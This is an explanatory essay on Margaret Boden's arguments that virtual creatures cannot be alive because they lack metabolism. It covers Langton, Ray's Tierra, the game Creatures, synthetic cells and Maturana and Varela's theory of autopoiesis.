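# Margaret Boden on artificial life, autopoiesis and whether mind requires life

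## Artificial life in the 1990s and the claim that programs can be alive

Margaret Boden (1936–2025) was a British philosopher and cognitive scientist who argued that nothing can be alive unless it metabolises. If she was right, the creatures in computer simulations of evolution are not alive, however closely they behave like living things. She also asked whether only living things can have minds, which would mean that no ordinary computer program could have one, though she never claimed to have proved that minds require life. Both arguments came out of her interest in artificial life, or A-Life, the study of life by building artificial systems, whether programs, robots or mixtures of chemicals.

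According to the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025), Boden took degrees in medical sciences and philosophy at Cambridge, studied psychology at Harvard, joined Sussex in 1965 and became the founding dean of its School of Cognitive and Computing Studies. She died on 18 July 2025, according to Academia Europaea's *Margaret Boden*. In 1996 she edited *The Philosophy of Artificial Life*, an Oxford anthology of work by leading A-Life enthusiasts and by biologists and philosophers, some of them sceptical.

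The field was then about nine years old. In September 1987 the computer scientist Christopher Langton had brought 160 researchers to Los Alamos for its first workshop. Langton reported in the *Whole Earth Review* the next spring that the most lifelike demonstrations all worked from the bottom up, with many simple parts following local rules and no rule describing the behaviour of the whole. He added that A-Life's equivalent of Turing's test for intelligence, if it had one, amounted to "I'll recognize life when I see it."

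### Models of life and instances of it

Bedau (1992), in *Philosophical Aspects of Artificial Life*, suggested that A-Life stands to biology roughly as artificial intelligence stands to psychology, and the vocabulary of the debate follows the same parallel. The philosopher John Searle had distinguished weak AI, which treats programs as tools for studying the mind, from strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind and not just simulate one. Weak A-Life is the use of computer models to state and test theories of life, and hardly anyone objects to it. Strong A-Life, as Boden used the phrase, is the claim that virtual creatures existing only in computers can be genuinely alive.

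Boden used the term "strong A-Life" more narrowly than Olson (1997). In *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, Olson also applied it to chemical creatures in a test tube and mechanical automata, and reserved the name "Computer-Generated Life" for organisms made by programming alone. So when Boden denied strong A-Life, she denied only what Olson called Computer-Generated Life. She left robots and artificial biochemistries to be judged separately.

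A simulated hurricane is not a hurricane, but as Bedau pointed out, some simulations do seem to produce the real thing. A program that proves theorems produces real proofs, and one that improvises jazz arguably produces real jazz. Whether a simulation of a living thing could itself be alive depends on whether life is like hurricanes in this respect or like proofs and jazz.

The psychologist Stevan Harnad thought the answer was fairly plain. In *Lively fights of fancy* (1997), his review of the anthology for Times Higher Education, he imagined a world in which Boeing 747s grow on trees and nobody understands flight. One group of researchers tries to build a plane. Another flies a virtual 747 on a giant screen, and the audience applauds until a child shouts that it is only a cartoon. Harnad wrote that no one would need a book on the philosophy of artificial flight to see that the child is right,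 because we can see whether something is flying. Life is different, in Harnad's view. We see animals and plants, but their being alive is not itself visible, which leaves people room to suppose that virtual creatures are alive too. He allowed that the simulation might still contain the true principles of flight, which a real plane built on them would demonstrate. His view is thus generous to weak A-Life but rejects strong A-Life. It relies heavily on the comparison with flight, however, and a believer in strong A-Life would say that life is more like proof.

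Harnad praised Boden's editing but thought that most of the philosophers in the volume were following the scientists' thinking about life and not leading it. (The book also drew a review from Michael Ruse (1999), the philosopher of biology, in *Minds and Machines*.)

### Functionalism, from mind to life

The reason for thinking that life might be like proof is functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that abstract organisation makes something a mind, whatever material carries that organisation. The "functions" are mappings, as in mathematics, not biological functions like those of a heart or a kidney. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, remarked that squads of angels jumping on and off immaterial pinheads could in principle satisfy Hilary Putnam's original definition. Functionalists normally assume some material base but think it makes no difference which.

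Langton applied the idea to life, writing in the *Whole Earth Review* that life is a property of the organisation of matter rather than of the matter itself. He held that if one could replace all of an organism's biomolecules with other entities that stood in similar functional relationships to one another, the result would show similar vitality. He concluded that life has its own "bio-logic", which one should be able to separate from its molecular "wetware".

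So far this commits Langton only to the view that living things need not be made of the usual materials, so a creature with an exotic chemistry could count as alive, and perhaps a machine could too. Boden observed that Langton here plainly takes living things to be material. But Langton (1986), in *Studying Artificial Life with Cellular Automata*, had already gone further. He named as the field's ultimate goal the creation of life in another medium, "ideally a virtual medium", and hoped for models "so life-like that they cease to be models of life". His own candidates existed in cellular automata, grids of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates its state according to its neighbours' states. Patterns can travel across such a grid and alter one another. Langton argued that because some of these patterns can carry out any computation, they could perform the functions of proteins and nucleic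 acids in a cell.

The replacement argument does not justify the large step from "any suitable material" to "a virtual medium." Replacing an organism's molecules with other physical parts leaves a physical organism, but it is disputed whether replacing them with patterns in a computation leaves an organism at all. Boden noted that many A-Life researchers themselves refused to take this step with Langton.

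### Tierra

Thomas Ray, a tropical biologist, did follow him, writing in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that he meant to "synthesize rather than simulate life". He would count a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, but he did not expect general agreement on this criterion.

His system, Tierra, is a virtual computer (a computer emulated in software) with a machine language of just 32 instructions. Ray set aside a "soup" of memory with room for 60,000 instructions and placed in it a single 80-instruction program he had written. This ancestor finds its own beginning and end, subtracts to get its length, obtains a block of memory of that size, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and sets the copy running. Once about 375 of these programs have filled the soup to 80 per cent, a routine called the "reaper" starts removing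 programs to make room, taking the old and the error-prone first. Variation comes mainly from copying errors, which Ray set at about one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

In Tierra, a single flipped bit can produce a parasite. Programs mark their parts with short patterns of ones and zeros, and one part calls another by searching for the complementary pattern. In the ancestor, 1100 marks the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program. If the third digit of the first pattern flips, the program's search for its own end stops at the start of its copying routine. The program then measures itself at 45 instructions instead of 80 and produces a daughter of that length, which has no copying routine and cannot reproduce on its own. But Tierra only prevents programs from overwriting each other's memory, so they can still read and run each other's code. If a neighbour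 within a few hundred instructions has a copying routine, the daughter's search finds it and the daughter uses it to reproduce.

Ray found hosts 79 instructions long that resisted these parasites, and a parasite that overcame the resistance. He also found hyper-parasites, which capture a parasite's processor and make it copy them instead. Programs that could replicate only in groups appeared in communities of hyper-parasites, followed by cheats that exploited the groups. Ray had designed none of this into the ancestor, which could only copy itself.

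Boden explained the parasites' success by saying that fitness in Tierra is defined as access to memory, so a species with shorter strings can fit more individuals into the same space. Her explanation is correct but incomplete, because Ray wrote no measure of fitness into the system. Programs compete for memory, his analogue of space, and for processor time, his analogue of energy. The system favours short programs if it gives every program an equal slice of time, but favours neither short nor long ones if the slices are proportional to length. Ray thought it very important not to specify fitness in advance. He called simulations in which the programmer fixes the genes and the fitness function beforehand "dead ended, not alive".

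Ray then wanted to run Tierra on a larger scale, because on a single machine a program of twenty to sixty bytes that copied itself quickly was unbeatable, and nothing more complicated could establish itself. *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) set out a plan to run it on the idle time of thousands of networked computers. Idle time varies with the owners' habits, so programs that could detect it and move towards it would have an advantage. Ray pictured them migrating daily around the planet to stay on the night side. He hoped for a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the geologically sudden appearance of diverse multicellular life. The programs run only on Tierra's virtual computer, so they could not escape into the host machines. Boden reports that Ray insisted this Digital Reserve was an experiment in creating new forms of life,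 though his proposal gave at least as much attention to the useful software that people might harvest from it.

Boden did not dispute that Tierra's programs replicate and evolve, which makes them alive by Ray's definition. But Ray offered that definition as his own conception of life, and Tierra's striking results cannot show that it is the right one.

### The two-part defence

Boden found the same two claims in Langton and Ray. The first is that creatures in cyberspace are not wholly immaterial, because computers are material things that need energy to run. The second is that the criteria of life are abstract, in that they require some material base but do not specify what kind.

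The two claims are harder to reconcile than they seem, as Olson showed by asking what is supposed to be alive. If it is a pattern of information, it cannot grow or die, since only particular copies of a pattern change. An elephant also embodies patterns at least as lifelike as any program's, so there would have to be a purely informational elephant in addition to the physical one. If the living thing is instead an electronic process, then the elephant's metabolism, which is a far more elaborate process, should count as a second living thing alongside the elephant. Either way, Olson argued, there ought to be a physical organism as well, a spidery object made of bits of the computer's metal and silicon that would leave "a wiry corpse" when the program stopped. He thought this the most defensible version of the view, and not obviously absurd.

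This creates a difficulty for Langton and Ray. If the living thing is a piece of hardware, then what that hardware does with matter and energy is relevant to whether it is alive, and they can no longer simply reply that the computer is plugged in.

### The list of vital properties

Life has no agreed definition, so Boden worked from the properties people normally mention: self-organisation, emergence, autonomy, growth, development, reproduction, adaptation, responsiveness and metabolism. She took self-organisation to be the central one. It is the spontaneous emergence and maintenance of order out of something less ordered, resulting from the system's own character (often in interaction with its surroundings) rather than from an outside designer.

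Self-organisation, defined this way, covers the rest of the list. The definition already includes emergence, autonomy and development. Growth and metabolism are ways a system maintains itself, responsiveness is part of its interaction with the environment, and reproduction and adaptation are forms of self-organisation. But self-organisation is not sufficient for life. In the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a mixture of liquids spontaneously forms visible whorls and circles. This order arises from the system's own activity, and nobody thinks the mixture is alive.

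About ten years after the Los Alamos workshop, Langton came to a similar conclusion about the whole list. He conceded in *A New Definition of Artificial Life* that an artefact could show all the outward functions of life without being alive, just as a thing can be black without being a raven. He thought such artefacts lacked purpose, which machines might acquire by reproducing and evolving on their own. This concession weakens the case for strong A-Life more than it weakens Boden's, because showing that a program is alive requires sufficient conditions for life, while showing that it is not requires only one necessary condition that it fails.

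Some theorists include a flow of energy in the definition of self-organisation. Boden preferred to define it abstractly and to add that living systems can realise it only through various kinds of energy flow. She thereby concedes a good deal to the functionalist, because if the central concept is abstract and most of the others are aspects of it, her case against strong A-Life has to rest on the remaining ones.

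### Should evolution be on the list?

Many biologists and some philosophers, including Bedau, would add evolution to the criteria for life. This would suit Ray, since evolving is what Tierra's programs do best. Boden had several objections.

Only populations evolve, so if evolution is a criterion of life, an individual lion or oak tree is no longer a paradigm of a living thing. A breeding population that had stopped evolving would be dormant at best. One could reply that an individual is alive if it belongs to a self-reproducing species that has evolved. But this casts doubt on whether sterile hybrids such as mules are alive, and it makes whether an animal is alive depend on something outside the animal.

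The criterion would also make creationism self-contradictory. Boden had no sympathy with creationism as biology, but she objected to making it false by definition, regardless of the evidence. She raised the same worry with a secular example. Genetic engineers might make a radically new organism that, for some deep reason, cannot vary and so cannot evolve. Even if it did everything else that organisms do, the criterion would require us to call it lifeless. She granted that such an organism may be physically impossible, since copying errors may follow from the second law of thermodynamics, but it seems conceivable, and that is enough for a point about what the word "life" means.

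These last two objections apply only to someone who claims that evolution is part of what "life" currently means. A biologist could reply that science sometimes revises meanings, and Boden agreed. Evolutionary theory explains and connects so much in biology that it may properly change how we conceive of life. Even Brian Goodwin and Stuart Kauffman, who regard self-organisation as more fundamental than evolution, accept that natural selection shapes which living things survive. Boden therefore included evolution in the list provisionally, despite the difficulties, whereas Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, the biologists behind the theory of autopoiesis, left it out of their definition.

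A functionalist can describe evolution as adaptive change through reproduction, variation and selection, and reproduction as self-copying, without mentioning matter or energy. Metabolism is the obvious exception, and the advocates of virtual life had little to offer in its place. When Langton listed the main jobs of biomolecules that his artificial molecules would have to do, he named catalysis, transport, structure, regulation, defence and information. He mentioned energy storage afterwards, as an additional role of fats and sugars. Ray put the word "metabolic" in quotation marks when he applied it to his programs. A running computer does meet the weakest of the three senses of "metabolism" that Boden went on to distinguish, which requires only dependence on energy.

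## 1998 to 2003: Boden's argument that life requires metabolism

Boden accepted that virtual creatures depend on energy, but denied that this is what biologists mean by metabolism. She made the case in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, a Sussex research report of January 1998, and published a shorter version in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1999. Boden (2003), in *Alien life*, adapted the article to consider how we would recognise life elsewhere in the universe. In all three works, she separated three increasingly demanding senses of "metabolism" and asked what would count as alive under each.

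### Energy dependency

In the weakest sense, a thing metabolises if it needs energy to exist and persist as a single material system. Virtual creatures meet this condition, because if someone unplugged the computers, cyberspace would disappear and strong A-Life, as Boden put it, "having once existed, would have died".

But volcanoes also seem to pass this test. Boden gave the volcano as an example of a material thing that does not metabolise, yet she also remarked that active volcanoes would not exist without the huge amounts of energy they involve. A volcano does not collect, store or spend energy, except in a weakly metaphorical sense, and it certainly does not budget it. Her two stronger senses of metabolism build on these activities.

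### Energy packets, and the case of Tibbles and Fido

The next sense of metabolism requires each individual to have its own finite supply of energy, which it uses up in its activities. It dies if the supply runs out and it cannot get more. Many A-Life programs give each simulated animal an energy level that rises when it eats or rests and falls when it forages, fights or mates. Some divide the energy among different drives, so that an animal may have enough left to mate but not to fight. Boden traced the idea back to a 1968 program by J. E. Doran in which a simulated rat chooses between looking for warmth and looking for food. The energy level in such a program is only a number. When it reaches zero, the rat stops because the programmer wrote a rule to stop it, even though the computer still has power.

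Robots ran on real energy packets before these programs existed. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two mechanical "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, which moved around the floor on battery power and stopped every so often to recharge. If metabolism meant only using one's own packet of energy, robots like these could count as alive. But they would not be examples of strong A-Life, because they are not virtual.

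In the abstracts of the 1999 article and of *Alien life*, Boden wrote that this sense of metabolism excludes strong A-Life. Her reason, in the 1998 report, was that the energy packets in A-Life programs are simulated and are not real stores of energy. But a virtual creature could be given a real one. Suppose that a virtual cat, Tibbles, and a virtual dog, Fido, each had its own real energy source. In an ordinary simulation, both run on the same supply, and "Tibbles is exhausted" describes only a number. With separate sources, Tibbles would stop when its own source ran down, whatever number the program had stored, and Fido could carry on.

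The abstracts' claim therefore holds for A-Life programs as people write them, but not for everything someone might build. In this sense of metabolism, virtual life fails to qualify only because nobody has wired the computer suitably. Boden's claim that strong A-Life is impossible must therefore depend on her third and strongest sense.

### Building and maintaining a body

Batteries powered the tortoises' behaviour, but Grey Walter had made their bodies, and nothing the tortoises did with their electricity kept those bodies in repair. Boden pointed out that no biologist takes a creature's body for granted, because how living bodies form and how they last until death are among the main puzzles of biology. The tortoises, Tibbles and Fido all lack metabolism in the third sense, which is the use and budgeting of energy to build and maintain the organism's own body as well as to power its behaviour.

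Boden argued that anything with metabolism in this sense must have a complex biochemistry. An organism cannot create matter from nothing, so it has to synthesise the new molecules it is made of. Like every physical thing, it tends towards disorder under the second law of thermodynamics, so it has to keep exchanging energy with its surroundings to stay as it is. The simplest conceivable organism would take energy from outside whenever it needed some, which would leave it as vulnerable as a computer in a power cut. If by chance it became able to store even a little energy, its evolutionary fitness would rise enormously.

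To store energy, the organism has to convert it into a substance it can keep, and later break that substance down to release the energy. It also needs an energy "currency", a substance that can power any of its internal processes. Life on Earth uses only three such currencies, including adenosine triphosphate (ATP). All this activity very likely produces waste, which further reactions must neutralise or excrete. The organism thus has to balance anabolism, which builds molecules up, with catabolism, which breaks them down.

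The step based on the second law is more secure than the one about storage, because the second law applies to any material body. The point about storage is an evolutionary claim about what organisms will typically be like, and Boden's own simplest organism does without storage.

### Simulated chemistry in *Creatures*

A programmer can also model chemistry, as the designers of the computer game *Creatures* did. The player hatches and rears small, cuddly-looking animals called norns, up to ten at a time, protects them from predators called grendels, and teaches them simple words and which foods are poisonous. The player rewards a norn by tickling its nose with the mouse and punishes it by slapping its bottom. Each norn's genes determine its appearance, its metabolism and the initial state of its brain, a neural network that starts with about 1,000 neurons and 5,000 synapses.

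The metabolism uses 255 virtual chemicals, which can vary in concentration, fuse, change into one another, decay or act as catalysts. The model also has emitters and receptors, which represent processes in the brain and body such as activity in the sense organs. The designers used these parts to build feedback loops that imitate glucose metabolism, the satisfaction of drives, the effects of toxins and the production of antibodies.

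Steve Grand, the main designer, told Boden by e-mail that he regarded the norns as primitive forms of life. Most players found themselves talking to the norns as if they were alive, and some mourned when one died, although they could hatch another by pressing a button. Boden admired the program but called it "a simulation, not a realization". It contains no glucose, and it is not even a chemically plausible simulation, since its 255 chemicals do not correspond to particular molecules. More accurate chemistry would not have changed her verdict, because even a perfect model of glucose metabolism breaks down no glucose and builds no body.

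Boden thought that words such as "eat", "food" and "hungry" strictly need quotation marks when they describe norns, but she conceded that "learn" does not, because norns change their behaviour as a result of their individual histories. On her view, a program that simulates learning well enough is learning, as with proof, but simulating metabolism does not produce metabolism, any more than simulating a hurricane produces a hurricane. Her argument against virtual life therefore does not depend on rejecting functionalism about everything.

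### Embedded robots, prostheses and frozen spores

Robots seem better candidates for life because they move around in the physical world and use real energy, but Boden denied that they are embodied. By "body" she meant the physical side of a living system, which the system's own metabolism creates and maintains as a unit, so a robot does not have one. The robots that interested A-Life researchers in the 1990s reacted directly to their surroundings instead of consulting a complex internal model of the world. Some had control systems copied from insect nervous systems, and others had evolved automatically over thousands of generations. Boden agreed that such robots are autonomous in a significant sense, and she called them embedded in the world.

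Roboticists usually mean much less by "embodied", so part of the disagreement is about what the word means. The rest is about whether self-maintenance has to be biochemical. Suppose a robot dug up ore, smelted it, machined its own replacement parts, stored energy and disposed of the slag. It would be using and budgeting energy to build and maintain its body, with little that a biologist would recognise as biochemistry. Boden's abstracts rule out living non-biochemical robots altogether, but the argument from the second law rules out only robots that do not make and repair themselves. The robots of 1998 did neither, and in the report she limited her verdict to robots "as currently envisaged".

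By Boden's definition, pacemakers, cochlear implants, peg-legs and the implanted circuits that let a paraplegic person move their leg muscles are not parts of the body, because metabolism does not produce them. Yet some are closely connected with metabolic functions, and an artificial hand may come to feel like part of the body to its user. Boden acknowledged that philosophers who treat chisels and walking sticks as extensions of our experienced world might want to count prostheses as bodily parts. She insisted only that prostheses are not strictly alive. It is reasonable for her to claim no more than this, because her argument needs a test for whether a whole organism is alive, and a person with a pacemaker passes it.

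Frozen spores are a harder case because they may not be metabolising. A hibernating animal keeps its metabolism to a minimum, and a seed or spore entombed for centuries may do the same, but biochemists might find that in some seeds or spores metabolism stops altogether. Boden was more or less willing to accept that possibility. People already speak of suspended animation, and they do not call a spore dead if it could still metabolise in suitable conditions. The requirement is therefore the capacity to metabolise, even if the organism does not always use it. A virtual creature such as a norn still fails this requirement, since no change of conditions would make it start building itself out of molecules.

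### Artificial life with a real chemistry

Boden's argument does not require living things to have a natural origin. She thought artefacts with an exotic biochemistry might well deserve to be called alive. In principle the chemistry need not even be based on carbon, though carbon may be the only element that can form enough stable and complex molecules. She cited the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that even alien biochemistries would share some general features with ours. For example, their molecules would spread by diffusion rather than through dedicated channels, and would fit together by matching shapes rather than by precise positioning. In 1998 she saw nothing in A-Life that pointed towards such artefacts.

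Laboratories have since made considerable progress with familiar biological molecules. Park and Jo (2026), in *Bottom-Up Synthetic Biology for Artificial Cell Design*, described an artificial cell in which a light-driven protein pumps protons across a membrane. The resulting gradient powers an enzyme that makes ATP, which fuels the production of more of the pump and the enzyme. This is a small piece of metabolism in the third sense, because the cell uses energy to make some of its own working parts. *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis* reports a cell that both copies DNA and makes lipids of the kind that form its membrane. But Park and Jo found that nobody had yet combined metabolic reactions, protein synthesis, division and energy production in one compartment. *Accounts on Synthetic Cells* (2026), a review published that November, still lists building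 an energy-harvesting module from scratch as "an outstanding task".

In July 2026 Kate Adamala's group at the University of Minnesota announced the SpudCell, which it had assembled from non-living components. It grows, copies its DNA and divides, but its genome contains no genes for metabolism. The researchers feed it by fusing it with other vesicles that carry sugar, lipids, enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins. It breaks down after about five generations, according to *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* (Youmshajekian, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) called it "not alive by any definition" because it depends on supplied materials and has no good way to remove waste. Boden would have given much the same reasons. But the SpudCell also cannot yet evolve without help, so it does not test her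 metabolism criterion in isolation.

### Could metabolism come off the list?

Boden ended the 1998 report with an objection to her own view. The list of vital properties can change, so metabolism might be removed from it. She had been willing to add evolution despite its counterintuitive consequences, and Langton hoped to add the "lambda parameter", a numerical measure of order and novelty on which all living things would fall within a narrow range. Someone who removed metabolism could still insist that living things are physical, and treat metabolism as a universal feature of the life we happen to know.

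Boden answered that evolution belongs in the concept of life because it explains so much, whereas no scientific discovery supports removing metabolism. Biochemistry has only strengthened the everyday belief that metabolism is crucial. The one motive for removing it, or for weakening it to mere energy dependency, is a prior commitment to functionalism about life, and to strong A-Life in particular, and that begs the question.

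Some defenders of digital life keep an energy requirement but reach the opposite conclusion from Boden. In *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*, Koh and Ling (2023) proposed that life requires a boundary, a definite volume and an energy system of self-sustaining reactions. They argued that some digital organisms can count as alive under this definition. Presumably events in a computer must then count as reactions, and Boden would say that this changes the meaning of the requirement.

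A critic could ask whether Boden's own argument also begs the question, since she introduced the third sense of "metabolism" as the one biologists normally mean, and biologists have studied only terrestrial organisms. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* (Rennard 2004), which defends the research programme, raises this difficulty for every definition based on observed properties. We know only one instance of life, so observation alone cannot tell us which of its features are essential. If Boden had relied on usage alone, a functionalist could fairly accuse her of mistaking features of life on Earth for essential features of all life.

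Besides how the word "life" is used, Boden could rely on the argument from the second law of thermodynamics. This argument does not depend on terrestrial examples, since any material body that lasts through its own activity must keep renewing itself. But it applies only to material bodies, and Boden called metabolism a necessary feature of "self-organizing bodily creatures". Langton and Ray dispute that living things must be bodily creatures.

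The comparison with evolution is a stronger argument, because functionalists also accept that a revision of the concept of life should help biologists explain something. Dropping metabolism from the concept would remove the feature that explains how organisms persist, and it is hard to see what biologists would gain in exchange. Evolutionary theory can already cover both Tierra's parasites and natural ones without anyone calling the programs alive, so the revision isn't needed to get a single theory of both, which Ray could cite as a benefit.

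### What would a virtual organism be?

Olson's question of what the living thing is supposed to be bears directly on the gap in Boden's argument. Besides the pattern, the process and the piece of hardware, Olson considered a fourth answer, that virtual organisms inhabit an artificial world created by the programmer. He concluded that this would make strong A-Life either absurd or uninteresting. It is absurd if it means that programmers literally create new worlds by typing, and uninteresting if it means that a norn is alive only in the way that a character in a novel is. The hardware is the only remaining candidate, so the claim that programs can be alive amounts to claiming that programming can bring parts of a computer to life.

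If Olson is right, a virtual creature is a bodily thing, so Boden's test applies to it. Tibbles would be a changing collection of bits of metal and silicon. Those bits wear out, and nothing Tibbles does replaces them or makes new ones. A dedicated battery would not help, because it would power the hardware without rebuilding it. Boden's argument is therefore stronger when combined with Olson's, though it still will not persuade anyone who thinks that a pattern or an artificial world can contain living things.

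Rennard does think so. Olson had compared computer-generated organisms to computer-generated mountains. Rennard replies that the comparison fails because designers control a simulation, whereas an artificial world's behaviour emerges from its own local laws and its designer cannot predict it. He concludes that artificial worlds differ in kind from simulations. But a weather model also applies local laws, and forecasters must run it to find out what it will do, yet it produces no rain. Emergence may show that a program really has some abstract property, such as self-copying, but it cannot show that the program has a property that consists in acting on physical matter.

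Rennard also draws on the physicist Steen Rasmussen, who argued that life in a computer is possible because life is a physical process and a universal computer can simulate any physical process. The conclusion follows only if simulating life produces life, which is the point in dispute. Rasmussen also held that the reality inside the computer has the same status as ours, and asked why one should have priority over the other. John Sullins objected that this is circular, since the artificial world would already have to be as real as ours before it could contain truly living things. Rennard found the objection interesting but asked how we know that our own reality is the basic one. Even if it is not, virtual creatures such as norns still depend on computers within it, while computers can run without them.

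Rennard did not claim to have proved that virtual life is possible, and he conceded that the belief that computers can reproduce any physical process "remains a matter of faith". He expected the dispute to fade as programs acquired more of the properties of life and people changed their idea of what life is. But he also reported that Bedau and colleagues had measured adaptation in several artificial worlds and found that it soon levelled off, unlike evolution in the biosphere. A later study, he added, had found similar results with Tierra. Ray's programs therefore seem to have failed his own test of open-ended evolution, whether or not they met Boden's test of metabolism.

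## 2000: Boden's assessment of autopoiesis

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined life, as Boden later did, by the way an organism makes its own body. They called this autopoiesis, which means "self-making". Boden compared their idea with metabolism at the end of her 1998 report, and in 2000 she devoted a paper to it, *Autopoiesis and Life*, in the journal *Cognitive Science Quarterly*. She agreed with them that nothing confined to a computer can be alive, but disagreed with much of the rest of the theory, above all the claim that to live is to know.

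According to Randall Beer's *A Factory that Makes Itself*, most scientific answers to the question "What is life?" list either the material components of living things or their characteristics. Boden's vital properties are a list of characteristics. Maturana and Varela instead wanted to identify a single form of organisation that all living things share, whatever they are made of.

### The definition

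*Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components meeting two conditions.

The first condition is that the components, by interacting and changing, must continually regenerate the network that produced them. A car factory fails this condition because the cars it makes do not regenerate the factory. Maturana and Varela call a system that produces something other than itself "allopoietic". A ribosome is also allopoietic because, although ribosomes help to make some of the parts of ribosomes, no ribosome makes itself.

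The second condition is that the components must make the system a distinct unit by setting its boundaries in whatever space they occupy. Suppose a flask holds chemicals that catalyse one another's production. The mixture may well satisfy the first condition, but it fails the second because the glass holds it together.

An autopoietic system therefore works like a thermostat, but it holds its own organisation steady instead of a temperature. All its molecules may change. The definition does not mention molecules, however, and Boden noted that it could apply to a business or a whole society. To get from autopoiesis to life, Maturana and Varela add the words "in the physical space". They say that autopoiesis in the physical space is necessary and sufficient for life. In Boden's plainer English, living things are physical and produce and maintain their own bodily fabric. The basic case is the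 single cell, and a tree or a human body is a higher-level autopoietic system made of cells.

In his preface to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, the cyberneticist Stafford Beer used the idea of autopoiesis without the added words "in the physical space". He argued that firms, universities and whole countries survive by autopoiesis, and concluded that they must be alive: "That certainly sounds odd, but it cannot be helped." Maturana and Varela disagreed about whether societies are biological systems. Adding "in the physical space" is not enough to block Beer's conclusion, since he could answer that firms consist of people, who take up space. A better reply is that a firm does not produce the bodies of the people in it.

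### Zeleny's artificial cell

Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of autopoiesis in 1974, and Milan Zeleny developed it further in 1977. Zeleny's version, which Boden described in detail, is a two-dimensional cellular automaton with about twenty simple rules. Its "molecules" are units of substrate (the raw material), a few catalysts, and links, which may be free, bonded on one side or bonded on both. None of these represents a particular chemical.

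When a catalyst meets two units of substrate, it turns them into one free link and leaves a hole. Outside the catalyst's immediate neighbourhood, two free links can bond to start a chain, a free link can join an existing chain, and two chains can join end to end. A chain may eventually close on itself, forming a membrane that separates an inside from an outside.

Substrate can pass through the membrane into the holes inside, so the catalyst does not run out of material. Catalysts and free links cannot get out. Any link may disintegrate into two units of substrate, and this can break the membrane. The broken ends can then bond again, or a free link trapped inside can fill the gap. The membrane thus keeps together the ingredients that repair it. Different rules or quantities produce different membranes and behaviour, and some prevent the cell from forming.

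Boden accepted that this is an autopoietic system. On a strict reading that is a little generous, because the reactions she described make the cell's membrane but not the catalyst that drives its production.

When McMullin and Varela (1997) rebuilt the original model, they found that the published rules were not enough to produce autopoiesis. The model also needed an interaction they called chain-based bond inhibition, which the 1974 paper had left out and they rediscovered only by going through unpublished source code. This interaction keeps free links beside an existing chain from bonding with one another, so they stay mobile and available for repairs. For more than twenty years, nobody could have reproduced the theory's best-known demonstration from its published description. The need for this interaction shows how much a self-repairing membrane depends on details that the definition of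 autopoiesis leaves out, though it does not undermine the definition.

Zeleny, Maturana, Varela and Boden did not think the simulated cell was alive. It is autopoietic, but on a grid rather than in physical space. Maturana and Varela did not object to artificial life as such, and remarked that people might already have made some without knowing it. They had in mind biochemical systems that form themselves once a scientist has set up the right conditions. The SpudCell of 2026 would not satisfy them, since its makers supply its lipids.

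### Who maintains the boundary?

In *Autopoiesis and Life*, Boden used the requirement that a living thing make its own boundary to argue against strong A-Life. A virtual creature is only a scattered set of memory locations in the computer, and the set changes as the program runs. Anything that marks them off as one creature is the work of the engineer rather than the creature.

Tierra's operating system allocates each of Ray's programs one unbroken block of memory and stops other programs from writing in it. The example therefore supports Boden's claim, although the unbroken block makes it seem at first to be a counterexample.

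Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, found a similar difficulty in simulations that evolve robot controllers. An evolutionary algorithm selects among individuals, so the experimenter has to decide in advance what counts as an agent, and the agent cannot establish its own identity. Froese and Di Paolo suggested selecting instead for a medium in which a self-bounding system might emerge, but concluded that their own model did not meet all the criteria.

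Zeleny's cell is harder for Boden to dismiss. His rules refer to links and catalysts but not to cells, and the membrane results from what the links and catalysts do. An even simpler case comes from John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which every square of a grid is on or off. A square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off comes on if exactly three are. Under these rules a certain pattern of five squares, the glider, reappears every four steps one square further along a diagonal. No square belongs to the glider for long, and the pattern lasts only because each arrangement gives rise to the next.

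Randall Beer examined the glider in autopoietic terms in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). Beer and colleagues (2024) describe Conway's rules as a kind of physics that supports a kind of chemistry, in which closed networks of processes can generate and bound themselves. Conway's rules do not define gliders, and no engineer redraws a glider's outline as it moves.

Half of Boden's boundary argument fails as a general claim, because a virtual pattern can maintain its own boundary. The other half holds, because although the glider has an edge on the grid, the computer's memory contains only addresses whose contents change, and nothing there encloses anything. The argument therefore needs the premise that a living thing's boundary must be physical. Langton and Ray would reject that premise, just as they would reject the premise that living things must be bodily creatures,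 but they could then no longer cite Maturana and Varela in support.

Randall Beer treats the glider as a model and does not claim that it is alive. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, used it again as a toy model of precariousness, the condition of something that can easily cease to exist. A glider can break up, for example, when it collides with something. The paper distinguished systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility and illustrated each with the glider. The thermodynamic illustration can only be an analogy, since Conway's rules involve no energy. That lack of energy is enough to exclude the glider from metabolism in the third sense, regardless of its boundary.

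### Origins, interruptions and evolution

Boden thought that autopoiesis in the physical space closely resembles metabolism in the third sense, since both are physical processes by which an organism generates and maintains its body. The theory of autopoiesis is distinctive in its emphasis on the boundary. Maturana and Varela write of the "total subordination" of every change within the system to keeping it a unity, and they draw some unusual conclusions.

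On the autopoietic view, life began all at once. A system either produces its own boundary or does not, so nothing lies between the non-living and the living, and the first living thing was the first cell with a closed membrane. Many A-Life researchers took Stuart Kauffman's work on autocatalytic networks, in which molecules catalyse one another's formation, as an account of how life began with metabolism. For Maturana and Varela, such networks are not even partly alive, because a container sets their limits. Boden found this plausible, remarking that few people would call a metabolic network in a test tube an example of life.

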